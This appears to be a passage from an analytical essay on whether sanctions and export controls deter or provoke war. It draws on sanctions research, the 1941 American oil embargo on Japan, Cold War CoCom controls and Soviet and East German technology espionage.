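*Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) estimates how much trade restrains states from going to war. In its model, two governments can settle a dispute with a payment from one to the other, or they can fight. Each knows privately how much a war would hurt it, and has a reason to understate the damage, because the side that fears war more pays more for peace. Sometimes the understatements are so large that no settlement is possible, and war follows. The greater the two countries' combined losses from a war would be, the less often this happens.

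Mayer and colleagues estimated those losses from trade data for 1995 to 2021 and a war scenario modelled on the fighting since 2022. In the scenario, war causes economic damage equal to 31 percent of national output for Ukraine and 0.16 percent for Russia, and trade between them falls by 85 percent. They set the probability of war in 1995 at zero because Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders.

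After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia and bought more from the European Union. In the model, this shift reduced Ukraine's wartime losses by nearly two percentage points of consumption but raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points. Ukraine had less to lose by fighting, so it had less reason to make concessions.

Even in 2021, the model's estimated probability of war is only about 6 percent, and small errors in the trade data or the war scenario could change it considerably. The probability of peace equals the square of the two countries' combined losses relative to their 1995 level, so a fall of about 3 percent in those losses is enough to produce a 6 percent risk of war.

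Ukraine was also the threatened state, and it chose to buy less from a stronger neighbour. A simulation in which Western countries restrict their exports to Russia whether or not it attacks is more relevant to export controls. These sanctions slightly raised the probability of war, because Russia had less trade left to lose by fighting. Sanctions that would apply only if Russia invaded lowered that probability. A credible threat in 2021 to impose the West's 2022 sanctions raised the probability of peace from 94 to 97.5 percent, and a threat to impose the larger 2024 package raised it to nearly 100 percent.

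These simulations cover only part of the problem. War in the model comes from hidden information, so there is no closing window and no commitment problem. The model also omits the military strength an army loses when sanctions deprive it of components. It therefore includes the forfeited trade in the worked example but not the falling chance of victory. Adding that could make unconditional sanctions either safer or more dangerous than Mayer and colleagues find.

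Their conclusion that a credible threat could have prevented the 2022 invasion is also open to doubt. According to DiPippo and Blanchette, Putin's officials reportedly told him that sanctions would do more damage than they did, and he invaded anyway because he expected to win quickly. The model uses Russia's losses from the long war that followed, including about a million casualties, but in 2021 Putin was weighing the losses from a short one.

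### Sanctions and militarised disputes

Other researchers have looked for a general pattern in records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Many fall far short of war. In 1995, for example, a Nicaraguan coast guard vessel boarded four Honduran fishing boats and arrested their crews.

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, treated sanctions as signals of the sender's resolve and tested whether they made military force unnecessary. They found that the use of force became significantly more likely after a sanction, and that democratic senders were especially likely to end up in a militarised dispute. They argue that democratic governments commit themselves in public, so they suffer politically if they back down, yet they face pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own side nothing.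 A target may take such sanctions as a sign of weak resolve and stand firm, which leaves the sender to either retreat or escalate.

That would make the sender a likely source of the extra force, whereas the provocation effect concerns the target's readiness to fight. *Sanctioning violence* (Peterson and Drury, 2011) uses directed pairs of states, which count an action by state A against state B separately from an action by B against A. In data from 1914 to 2000, a state was more likely to become the target of a militarised dispute when other countries had sanctioned it, particularly when one of those countries was a large democracy. Peterson and Drury argue that sanctions mark a state out as an acceptable victim. This result concerns the danger to a sanctioned state from countries that took no part in the sanctions, so it is not evidence that sanctions provoke the target.

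Sanctions may also come before force simply because the sender is escalating towards it. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, found that a sanction in one year made violence between the two states more likely in the next, but his theory fitted the evidence well only for the years after the Cold War. He argues that states now often try economic pressure before they use force, as the United States did with Iraq before the wars of 1991 and 2003. In his account, the more the sender cares about the dispute, the more likely it is both to impose sanctions and to fight.

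The whole body of research has a selection problem. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, uses a game-theoretic model to show that senders who expect frequent conflict with a target are more willing to coerce it, and these pairs of states are the most likely to fight even without coercion.

Raw figures can make sanctions appear to cause war even when they have no effect, because governments impose them more often in serious disputes. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 pairs of states have serious disputes and a 20 percent chance of fighting, while the other 900 have minor disputes and a 1 percent chance. If governments impose sanctions in 80 of the serious disputes and 20 of the minor ones, and the sanctions have no effect on war, about 16 percent of the sanctioned pairs will still fight, compared with 1.4 percent of the others. Researchers can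 adjust for the seriousness of a dispute, but only as far as they can measure it. Threats make the comparison worse, as Venteicher explains, because targets that give in to them drop out of the data, leaving the more stubborn ones. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call the challenge that selection poses "insurmountable".

*Rethinking Economic Sanction Success* (Petrescu, 2010), which compares more similar states, suggests the opposite. Among countries that had already taken part in a militarised dispute, those that a large country or coalition had sanctioned for it were 8 percent less likely to join another within five years. The effect appeared only when the sender's economy was at least 100 times the size of the target's, which rules out most rivalries between great powers. The study found no effect when trade with the United States fell by half or more without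 an official sanction. This suggests that the public threat of further punishment, rather than the lost trade, deterred the sanctioned states.

However, only 30 countries in Petrescu's data had been sanctioned for a dispute, and she did not count a renewed clash between the same two states as a new dispute. A sanctioned country could therefore return to its original quarrel and still appear to have been deterred. Her data also mix export restrictions with import bans and financial measures. The statistics do not establish the size, or even the direction, of the provocation effect for strategic export controls between great powers.

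### When provocation is most likely

The theory gives more guidance than the statistics about where the danger lies. A cutoff is most likely to provoke an attack when five conditions hold together:

- **The good is vital.** Its loss must reduce the target's military or economic strength by enough to justify the cost of a war.
- **The target has no substitute.** In the worked example, if domestic production kept the chance of winning at 45 percent after two years, waiting would reduce the value of fighting by 5 instead of 30. The target would also stay strong enough to hold the sender to a settlement.
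- **The target's stock is shrinking but still large enough to fight with.** A target with no stock would see its chance of winning drop to 20 percent at once, when fighting is already worth nothing.
- **The target can seize an alternative source.** Oil fields within reach of its army meet this condition much better than chip plants that depend on foreign suppliers.
- **The target has no acceptable exit.** Either the sender's terms cost more than the leaders can bear, or they do not believe that giving way would restore supply.

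Tightening export controls in steps gives the target time to develop a substitute, which makes war less attractive, but also time to stockpile what it would need to fight. Staged controls are more dangerous when the target can store the restricted good but cannot learn to make it.

The sender has the most control over whether the target has a way out of the cutoff, since it decides what to demand and whether to keep its word. But a sender that wants to hold back a rival's technology indefinitely has no concession to ask for, so it can't offer a way out. It can still leave the target enough supply to make waiting tolerable. Copeland's proposal to keep selling China Taiwanese chips while withholding the machines that make them would do this, but it would also let China use the chips.

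## Did the American embargo push Japan into war in 1941?

Japan could store oil but produced little of it, and in August 1941 the United States, its main supplier, stopped selling it any. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to conquer South-East Asia, where the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) had oil. The cutoff explains much of why Japan fought when it did, but much less of why the two countries had become enemies, because Japan had been at war in China for four years and had already decided to push south when the oil stopped.

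### Three years of tightening

The first American step was a request with no legal force. Japanese aircraft had been bombing Chinese civilians, and Green's 1938 letter, *The Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control (Green)*, told 148 makers of aircraft parts that the government strongly opposed sales to countries that bombed civilians. This "moral embargo" ended exports of aircraft to Japan, according to the State Department's official account, *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*. According to Jaeik Ahn's *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo* (2024), the department extended it in December 1939 to the technology for making high-grade aviation gasoline, and two American oil firms cancelled contracts with Japan.

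A 1911 commercial treaty hindered compulsory measures because it barred the United States from singling out Japanese trade. In July 1939 the US government gave notice that it would end the treaty, which lapsed in January 1940. This stopped no shipments, but it left Japan without legal protection against an embargo.

| Date | American step | What Japan had just done | What Japan did next |
|---|---|---|---|
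| July 1938 | Moral embargo on aircraft | Bombed Chinese civilians | Continued the war in China |
| January 1940 | End of the commercial treaty | Interfered with American business in China | Pressed French Indochina for concessions from June |
| July 1940 | Export Control Act; licences for aviation gasoline and some scrap metal | Pressed French Indochina | Entered northern Indochina, 22–23 September |
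| 26 September 1940 | Ban on exports of iron and steel scrap, in force from 16 October | Entered northern Indochina | Allied itself with Germany and Italy, 27 September |
| December 1940 to spring 1941 | Controls on steel, copper and other metals | Joined the alliance | Decided on 2 July 1941 to occupy southern Indochina |
| 26 July 1941 | Freeze of Japanese assets | Moved into southern Indochina | Proposed a summit and drew up a plan for war |
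| 1 August 1941 | Cancellation of all petroleum licences for Japan | Moved into southern Indochina | Set a deadline for war preparations, 6 September |

The Export Control Act became law on 2 July 1940, almost three months before Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, so it can't have been a response to that move. It probably didn't cause the move either. Japan had begun pressing the French authorities there before France signed its armistice with Germany in June, and the Act gave the president power over all exports that mattered to American rearmament, whoever bought them. The ban on scrap exports came after the troops went in. Japan signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy the day after Roosevelt announced the ban, which was hardly enough time to negotiate an alliance in response.

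The United States quickly moved from licensing exports to refusing them. On 26 July 1940 Roosevelt added aviation gasoline of 87 octane or above and the best grades of scrap to the list of goods that needed a licence. The Evening Post (1940) reported that a Japanese spokesman said Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, had assured Japan's ambassador that this was not an embargo. But Casey (1940), the Australian minister in Washington, cabled home on 29 July that officials would issue no licences for these goods to any non-British country, including Japan. He also reported that the decision to require licences had been made without the State Department's knowledge.

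Japan bought more than two million tons of American scrap in the year before the July order. According to *U.S.A. Embargoes*, a newspaper report from that July, Japanese buyers had greatly increased their purchases because they expected an embargo. Despite this stockpile, the early controls had their clearest denial effect on steel production. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, finds that the September ban forced Japan to draw down its reserves and run its mills well below capacity, and prevented any significant growth in steel output during the war.

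### The oil that kept flowing

The State Department's *Economic measures by the United States affecting trade with Japan* lists eleven more proclamations that Roosevelt signed between December 1940 and May 1941. Oil was the main exception to these controls. In *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, a State Department memorandum of April 1941, Yost calculated that the department had licensed 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan since the previous July. That was more than twice Japan's normal annual imports from all countries before the war. The department had also licensed about 22 million barrels of crude oil, three-quarters of which had not yet been shipped.

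The ban on aviation gasoline had an 87-octane limit, which covered only the fuel that American military aircraft used. Yost wrote that most of the gasoline on its way to Japan was good enough for aircraft or needed only simple treatment. Many applicants openly stated that the gasoline was for the Japanese army or navy. In the Japanese statistics that Ahn reproduces, imports of aviation gasoline rose from 70,000 kilolitres in 1939 to 230,000 in 1940 and 240,000 in 1941, even though supplies largely stopped that summer. Some of these imports may have come from the Dutch East Indies, but the 1940 control clearly failed to keep aviation fuel from Japan, and it gave Japanese buyers a strong reason to buy quickly.

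Yost proposed lowering the limit to about 65 octane and holding other petroleum exports to pre-war quantities, but only after Japan's foreign minister had returned from Europe and Japan had renewed its oil contract in the Indies. In mid-July the limit was still 87 octane. The State Department issued a petroleum rule on 20 June, but a general licence let firms ship certain products from every coast except the Atlantic, so tankers for Japan could keep loading in California. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, counted 4.65 million barrels leaving for Japan in the 11 weeks to 31 May, more than in the previous eight months. His totals are lower than Yost's and may cover fewer products, but they show the same rush.

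American officials knew that they were fuelling Japan's war in China, but said they feared a worse war if they stopped. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explained in July 1941 that an oil embargo would probably have led Japan to use force against British or Dutch colonies, at a time when the American services could not fight in two oceans. By Bacon's count, holding off had gained two years, during which the United States had strengthened the Philippines and encouraged the British and Dutch to reinforce Singapore and the Indies.

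### How the freeze became an embargo

On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders met before the emperor and decided to occupy southern Indochina, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Bases there would put Singapore, the Philippines and the Indies within reach of Japanese forces. According to Morton's US Army history, *Japan's Decision for War*, Roosevelt was following the leaders' debate through decoded Japanese messages.

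Roosevelt's cabinet agreed on 18 July to freeze Japanese assets in reply. The president still opposed cutting off oil, because he thought Japan would then attack the Indies. According to Ickes's diary, he told the cabinet on 24 July that he wanted to put a noose around Japan's neck and give it a jerk now and then. But he declined to exempt oil from the freeze. A Treasury official's note of the meeting, which Ahn quotes, records Roosevelt saying that the policy could change from day to day without a new order. Welles added that an interdepartmental committee would decide.

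From 26 July 1941, a Japanese buyer of American oil needed both an export licence for the oil and a Treasury licence to pay for it with frozen dollars. The Treasury licence depended on a committee made up of Dean Acheson of the State Department and one official each from the Treasury and the Justice Department.

The applications then went nowhere, although the written policy allowed some sales:

- **29 July.** Acheson told the committee that Welles wanted it to take no action on Japanese applications until the following week.
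- **30 July.** George Luthringer, a State Department economist, proposed a timetable. The United States would issue no licences for two weeks while it watched Japan. For two months after that it would trade oil for silk, up to the average quantities of 1935–36, and then perhaps agree on limited trade.
- **31 July.** Welles, in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, recommended banning oil suitable for making aviation fuel and limiting the rest to the 1935–36 amounts. He mentioned that the committee was holding applications "without action". Roosevelt wrote "SW OK. FDR" on the letter.
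- **1 August.** Welles (1941), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs*, cancelled every petroleum licence for Japan from midnight. A State Department press release invited the holders to apply again under the new limits.
- **7 August.** The Treasury Department (1941) set out a procedure under which it would refuse to release money for oil unless the exporter already had an export licence. Its officials were also considering whether Japan should have to spend its unfrozen dollars first.
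- **11 August.** The State Department told customs in Los Angeles that it had licensed some petroleum for Japan, subject to a Treasury licence.
- **16 August.** Acheson reported to Welles that Japan had applied for $2.1 million worth of oil. Exporters had licences for $180,000 of it, about 9 percent, and the committee was blocking even that by not releasing the money.

By then Japan was getting no American oil, although the rules still allowed it a pre-war quota. Japan's ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, complained to Roosevelt on 28 August. Roosevelt answered that Japan could have oil within its quota, but he did nothing to make the committee release the money.

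The United States also had to keep Japan from buying oil elsewhere. On 4 August Acheson told Dutch representatives that if they refused export licences for oil, Washington would refuse the matching payments. The Dutch and British stopped their sales, and in late September the State Department formally asked both not to resume them. By then, two months after the freeze, the temporary delay had become a joint embargo by the three governments.

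### Accident, Acheson or policy?

Historians disagree about who intended this. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that Roosevelt meant to keep selling Japan some oil but that bureaucratic confusion prevented it. Jonathan Utley agreed about Roosevelt's intention but argued that Acheson imposed an embargo on his own initiative. Record's account is similar to Utley's, but he blames hardliners in the State and Treasury departments more broadly, who believed Japan would back down under pressure.

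Ahn rejects both explanations. He finds it hard to believe that a president who thought an oil embargo could start a Pacific war would let his officials impose one against his wishes. He thinks Acheson moved cautiously towards an embargo while watching Japan's reaction and bringing in the allies, with tacit support from Roosevelt and Cordell Hull, the secretary of state. He points out that Welles ordered the first delay and told Roosevelt about it, and that neither Roosevelt nor Hull acted on Nomura's complaint. Hull had said by telephone on 2 August that only force would stop Japan, and had described a complete oil cutoff as a penalty it deserved.

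The documents support each account in part. The Treasury's August procedure looks like the muddle Anderson describes, since officials were also holding applications for cotton and pencil slats until someone settled a policy. Acheson's report of 16 August shows him deliberately stopping oil that had an export licence, as Utley argues, but he was reporting it to his superior, which he would be unlikely to do if he were defying him. Ahn's case is stronger on the delay than on the embargo, because in the letter Roosevelt approved, Welles also said that the committee would later grant licences under the new limits. Ahn supposes that Acheson was following Luthringer's timetable, but the second stage of that timetable was renewed trade, which never happened.

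Most likely, Roosevelt approved a pause in sales, and he and Hull later chose not to end it. The record suggests several possible motives. Resuming sales might have looked like a retreat, Roosevelt may have come to think a Japanese advance was inevitable, and he needed the hardliners' support for his policy in Europe. Welles told his British counterpart on 9 August that the United States should not relax its economic measures while it used talks to postpone a conflict.

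Whether the United States intended to cut off all oil made little practical difference to Japan. The published policy allowed oil exports, but Japanese officials could see that no oil was arriving. They had good reason to judge their future access by actual deliveries.

### How long would the oil last?

Estimates of Japan's dependence on foreign oil vary, but all are high. The historian Edward Miller, whom Ahn cites, put Japan's total oil demand in 1938 at 7.31 million kilolitres (a kilolitre is about 6.3 barrels), or 609,000 a month. Japan and its empire produced 15 percent of that. Miller's figure for purchases from the United States alone is 5.53 million kilolitres, which exceeds the 5.16 million that the Japanese statistics give for imports from all countries, so his numbers may be too high. Record reports that Japan imported 90 percent of its oil and bought 75 to 80 percent of those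 imports from the United States. Together, these shares imply that the United States supplied 68 to 72 percent of Japan's oil.

Japan had stockpiled oil heavily. Its imports rose 21 percent between 1939 and 1940, from 4.87 to 5.90 million kilolitres, then fell to 1.33 million in 1941. According to Record, the reserve after the cutoff would cover no more than 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. By Miller's consumption figure, that would be 11 to 14.6 million kilolitres, though the reserve was smaller if his figure is too high.

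The time to exhaustion is the stock divided by the gap between monthly use and monthly production. If production covered 15 percent of normal use, the stock had to supply the other 85 percent, so a stock large enough for 18 to 24 months of normal use would last about 21 to 28 months in peacetime. If fighting raised consumption by a third (an assumed figure), the same stock would last 15 to 20 months.

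That range is consistent with what the navy told the emperor, but officials gave several different estimates:

| Who estimated | When | Estimate | Oil runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American naval intelligence and export-control officials | March–April 1941 | Enough for two years of war | Two years after a cutoff |
| Admiral Osami Nagano, navy chief of staff | After the July freeze | Enough for a year and a half of war | Early 1943 |
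| Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Planning Board | 6 September 1941 | Exhausted by the next summer, even with strict civilian rationing | June or July 1942 |
| Hideki Tojo, prime minister | November 1941 | No military fuel in two years | Late 1943 |

Suzuki's date comes at least six months before Nagano's, so the two men were almost certainly describing different reserves or using different assumptions. Japanese leaders had no agreed figure, but they agreed that reserves were falling and that every month of talks used up fuel they would need if the talks failed.

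Japan tried to make synthetic fuel and cut civilian consumption, but Morton finds that these measures did not end its dependence on American, British and Dutch oil. Replacing that oil was much harder than refining it. The American officials who studied Japan's oil position in spring 1941 thought its refineries were already good enough to make a ban on aviation gasoline pointless. They concluded that only a ban on all petroleum would hurt Japan, and that its one remaining option would then be to seize the Dutch East Indies.

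### From a warning to a deadline

At first, Nagano treated Japan's limited oil as a reason for peace. He gave the emperor an estimate that the stock would last a year and a half, and he doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. He recommended leaving the Tripartite Pact and coming to terms with Washington. The army disagreed, arguing that the stock was large enough for a war and that leaving the pact might not change American policy.

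The cutoff led Japan to plan for war and to seek talks within the same few weeks. By mid-August the army and navy had agreed on a plan for simultaneous attacks on the Philippines and Malaya, followed by an advance on the Indies. According to Morton, this was Japan's first strategy for an offensive war against a coalition of Western powers. In the same month the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, proposed a meeting with Roosevelt.

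Suzuki gave his estimate at the 6 September conference, arguing that Japan's strength was declining daily. Nagano now argued for war, saying that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted and should therefore fight. The conference agreed to complete military preparations by the end of October and to decide on war if diplomacy showed no promise by early October. On 24 September the army and navy chiefs pressed for a decision by 15 October, citing dwindling supplies and the coming change in the weather.

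But the talks, and then Konoye's government, broke down over China, because Washington wanted Japanese troops to leave. On 14 October Konoye urged Tojo, his war minister, to give in for a time and avoid war with America. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo succeeded him on 18 October.

Tojo's government reviewed the decision and reached much the same conclusion on 5 November. Tojo warned his colleagues that in two years "ships will stop moving" and that Japan would become a third-class nation if it sat still. The conference set a deadline of 25 November, later extended to the 29th, and Japan made the final decision to go to war on 1 December. Its main objective was South-East Asia, and it raided Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

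### Trigger and cause

The case that the embargo triggered the war rests on this change over the autumn. Record argues that the embargo provoked Japan instead of cowing it, and the political scientist Bruce Russett also treats it as the trigger. Morton reports that the strength of the American and British reaction to the Indochina move surprised Japanese leaders and made them review whether the country was ready for war. All the conditions that make a cutoff likely to provoke an attack were present. Oil was vital, Japan had no substitute, its reserve was shrinking but still large enough to fight with, the Indies were within reach, and its leaders would not accept the American terms.

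The argument that Japanese expansion was the root cause of the war rests on plans made well before the freeze. The army's 1936 programme called for expansion into South-East Asia, by peaceful means if possible. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics, and in January 1941 pilots were photographing the Malayan coast while officials printed currency for use in occupied territory. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto ordered work on a Pearl Harbor attack around the same time. These measures show that the embargo did not create Japan's ambition to expand, but they do not prove that Japan would have attacked in 1941 with its oil supply intact, because armed forces often prepare for wars they never fight.

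Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, but he also holds that the embargo left Japan to choose between economic suffocation and giving up its empire. The collapse of Konoye's government supports both claims. Fear of running out of oil explains why Tojo would not wait, but his refusal to leave China ruled out the alternative to war. The embargo would have been much less dangerous if Japan's government had been prepared to withdraw.

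Besides oil, the naval balance gave Japan a reason to hurry. At the end of 1941 its navy had about 70 percent of the tonnage of the American navy. Japanese naval planners expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, because Congress had ordered an enormous building programme in July 1940. Leaders who believed that war was coming anyway would have had a motive for preventive war even if Japan had enough oil.

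Japan and the United States each tried to deter the other, and both failed. Japan had joined the Tripartite Pact partly to keep the United States out of a war by threatening it with two enemies, but the pact convinced many Americans that Japan was part of Hitler's plans. The United States stationed its fleet in Hawaii, sent long-range bombers to the Philippines and cut off Japan's trade. Acheson thought any rational Japanese would expect an attack on America to end in disaster. Many Japanese leaders expected to lose a long war, but they hoped that heavy casualties would persuade the Americans to settle, and they preferred that gamble to the American terms.

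The earlier steps had not deterred much either. Japan responded to each one by buying more and then making another move, first occupying northern Indochina, then signing the Tripartite Pact, then occupying southern Indochina. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, argued in September 1940 that respect for America's potential power had kept Japan from going further, and this is hard to rule out because nobody can observe the moves Japan decided against. But American officials most feared an attack on the Indies, and Japan held off from that while it could still buy oil. Other things also held it back, including the war in China and the lack of a plan. Even so, the timing is better evidence that the remaining trade restrained Japan than that the existing bans did.

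### What a ration might have changed

Suppose the committee had released the money and American oil had covered half of Japan's normal use (an assumed figure). Japan's own production would have covered another 15 percent, leaving its reserve to supply the remaining 35 percent. Stocks worth 18 to 24 months of normal use would then have lasted 51 to 69 months, until November 1945 at the earliest, and Suzuki and Tojo could not have told their colleagues that the fleet would soon be stuck in port.

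The ration Roosevelt approved was less generous than it looked. In the same letter of 31 July, Welles recommended ending imports of Japanese silk and purchases of Japanese gold, both of which earned Japan dollars. Without that income, Japan would have had to pay for its ration mostly from existing funds, the largest part of which was frozen. Luthringer's plan to exchange silk for oil would have been easier to sustain.

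A ration would also have left Japan dependent on a government that could withdraw it at any time, as the events of August had just shown. Record doubts that any Japanese statesman could have accepted such dependence for long. A ration would not have slowed American shipbuilding either, so the Japanese navy's argument for an early war would have grown stronger each year.

Japan proposed a limited bargain on 20 November, when Nomura offered to withdraw Japanese troops from southern Indochina immediately if the United States would supply oil, restore trade and stop interfering in Japan's settlement with China. The offer shows that the cutoff gave the United States some bargaining power, because Japan was willing to reverse the move that had led to the freeze. Hull thought the conditions on China amounted to surrender. American officials drafted their own temporary agreement, which the US army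 and navy favoured because they wanted time to reinforce the Philippines. But China protested bitterly, Churchill supported the protest, and Hull never presented the draft to Japan.

Even a short agreement might have mattered, because the Japanese chiefs of staff wanted to attack before the weather turned, and missing the season could have delayed them by many months. Germany's slowing advance in Russia had already made some Japanese leaders hesitate, and in early December the Soviet army counter-attacked outside Moscow. By the spring of 1942 Japan would have had a weaker ally and faced a stronger American garrison in the Philippines. Tojo might still have chosen to fight, but persuading the navy would have been harder.

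## Have export controls weakened Soviet and Russian arms?

Western export controls probably held back Soviet military electronics, though espionage made up for some of the delay. The Soviet Union was under these controls for more than forty years and never went to war with the countries that imposed them, whereas Japan went to war four months after it lost American oil. The Soviet case therefore shows how long denial affects a rival's weapons. Russia has faced partial controls since 2014 and a near-embargo since 2022, but it has kept building missiles and drones with foreign parts.

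### How CoCom's embargo worked

CoCom, the committee that coordinated the Western embargo, met in Paris and had no founding treaty. The National Academies describe three categories of controlled goods: munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use products. Members could not sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc unless they all agreed to an exception for that sale. Each member therefore had a veto, and Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, notes that the United States used its veto most. According to the CIA, members revising the lists considered each item's possible military use and how well the Soviet Union could already make it.

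CoCom loosened the embargo by shortening the lists and by granting more exceptions. In 1958 members cut the embargoed items from 181 to 118 and dropped their limits on the quantities of other goods, as Time's *Cutting the List* reported. During the détente of the 1970s they granted thousands of exceptions a year. Under one of them, the American firm Bryant Grinder sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet ballistic missiles.

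Controls tightened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. President Carter suspended grain sales and new licences for dual-use goods. He also stopped equipment bound for the Kama River truck plant, because Soviet units had driven its trucks into Afghanistan. American officials were by then trying to control know-how as well as products. The Pentagon's Bucy Report of 1976 had argued that even commercial computers should be controlled because using them would prepare Soviet society to develop advanced technology. At the end of the Cold War, CoCom cut its main list of civilian technologies by a third and, a year later, by half, according to Tech Monitor. The two cuts left about a third of the items.

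Western companies complained that Washington switched trade on and off like a light, and Soviet planners had the same reason for distrust.

### What Soviet spies brought home

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who assessed stolen technology, began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000, and France shared the material with the United States. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes the system behind the thefts. Soviet weapons designers requested particular Western documents and machines from the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms development. The commission divided the requests among the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry and other agencies. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases,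 which the Americans valued at $1.4 billion.

By the early 1980s the agencies were collecting 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year. Roughly 90 percent of the documents were unclassified, and many came from conferences and public databases. Soviet military researchers used about half the hardware and a fifth of the documents. The most valuable items were harder to get. Western governments had probably restricted about three-quarters of the acquisitions that Soviet officials ranked as most significant, and the intelligence services helped obtain about 90 percent of them.

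Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved five years of development. Stolen technology typically shortened research by up to two years for late-stage projects and up to five for early-stage ones. Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the Soviet Union still took about as long as before to bring a new weapon into service. Designers used the time they saved mainly to build more sophisticated weapons.

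These figures came from Soviet ministries, whose managers had reason to exaggerate their savings, and an American department that wanted tighter controls published them. Even so, the claimed financial benefit was modest. The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. If the commission set aside half a billion roubles a year for purchases, its budget over that period was 2.5 billion. It may not have spent all of that, and the ministries counted each saving for only one year, but the programme seems to have been more useful for saving time than for saving money.

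Sources also give different figures for how often the spies succeeded. The American white paper reports that the agencies met about a third of requests each year, wholly or partly. *The Farewell Dossier*, an account by Weiss, a White House official who worked on the case, says that the KGB's technology officers met two-thirds to three-quarters of theirs. The two figures may be compatible. If unmet requests stayed on the list and each had a one in three chance of being met every year, 70 percent would be met within three years. Western security would then have delayed more acquisitions than it prevented.

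Vetrov also named more than 200 KGB technology officers. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources, and Weiss says that Soviet technology collection never recovered. He also describes a CIA operation, which he had proposed, that slipped faulty chips and flawed plans into the KGB's supply, but he gives no estimate of the damage. East German records, however, suggest that the Soviet bloc as a whole went on collecting successfully, since the number of items reaching East Germany's foreign intelligence service peaked in 1988.

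### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The Soviet navy's best-known gain from a breach of export controls came when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold it computer-controlled milling machines, in violation of CoCom's rules. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, which American analysts discovered in 1987. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines, also against the rules. One supplier's breach thus made another more likely, because a company that obeyed the embargo would only have lost the sale.

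Congress punished both companies with a three-year ban on selling their products in the United States. Marks cites an estimate that the Pentagon might have to spend as much as $8 billion on new ways to track the quieter submarines. The machines were probably not the only reason the submarines became quieter. The American white paper of 1985, published before anyone in Washington knew about the propellers, listed a stolen acoustic analyser among the equipment that had helped the Soviet navy reduce their noise.

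### Measuring the value of espionage in East Germany

Economists have measured the benefits of stolen technology most carefully for East Germany, where an intelligence database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimate that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry had been 30 percent as productive as West Germany's (a hypothetical figure), it would have been 26 percent as productive without espionage.

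Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe the method in an earlier working paper of the same title. They used keywords assigned by the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, to match 189,725 items from its informants to 16 industries. They then tested whether East Germany closed more of the productivity gap in industries where more information had arrived. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They controlled for each industry's initial gap and for patents, as a stand-in for each country's own research.

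The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, so the researchers ran tests that used only informants who were already active at the start of the period, or that used the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. The researchers also tested whether the stolen information predicted the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, where it should have made no difference, and found no effect.

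In the working paper, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information from espionage reduced the productivity gap between West and East Germany by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and industries that were already close to the West German level gained most. About two-thirds of the items that the researchers could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics, yet West German productivity in that sector was still 416 percent higher than East German productivity in 1989. The researchers estimate that it would have been 562 percent higher without espionage.

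The timing of East German spying also roughly fits the idea that it substituted for trade. The yearly flow of information declined through most of the 1970s, when détente made legal trade easier, and grew from 1979 as the embargo tightened. Other things changed at the same time, including East Germany's decision to invest heavily in microchips, so the timing only suggests a link. Détente also made spying easier for the Soviet Union, which complicates the picture further. Weiss recalls that about a third of one 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers.

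Stolen technology tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that the programme ultimately failed for this reason, and because secrecy is incompatible with good science. Glitz and Meyersson also find evidence of the displacement, but conclude that the programme succeeded in raising productivity. Their results cover civilian industry in one of the bloc's most advanced economies, so they provide little direct evidence about Soviet weapons. They also don't measure how much more East Germany would have gained by buying the same technology openly.

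### How far behind did the Soviet Union stay?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years over the Soviet Union. The Defense Department later used the Farewell documents to calculate how much Soviet acquisitions had narrowed the lead in microelectronics. CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* quotes a 1983 intelligence estimate that compared the technology each side could put into future weapons. Weiss reports that in 1994 Roald Sagdeev, who had advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on science, gave his own figure for the Soviet lag.

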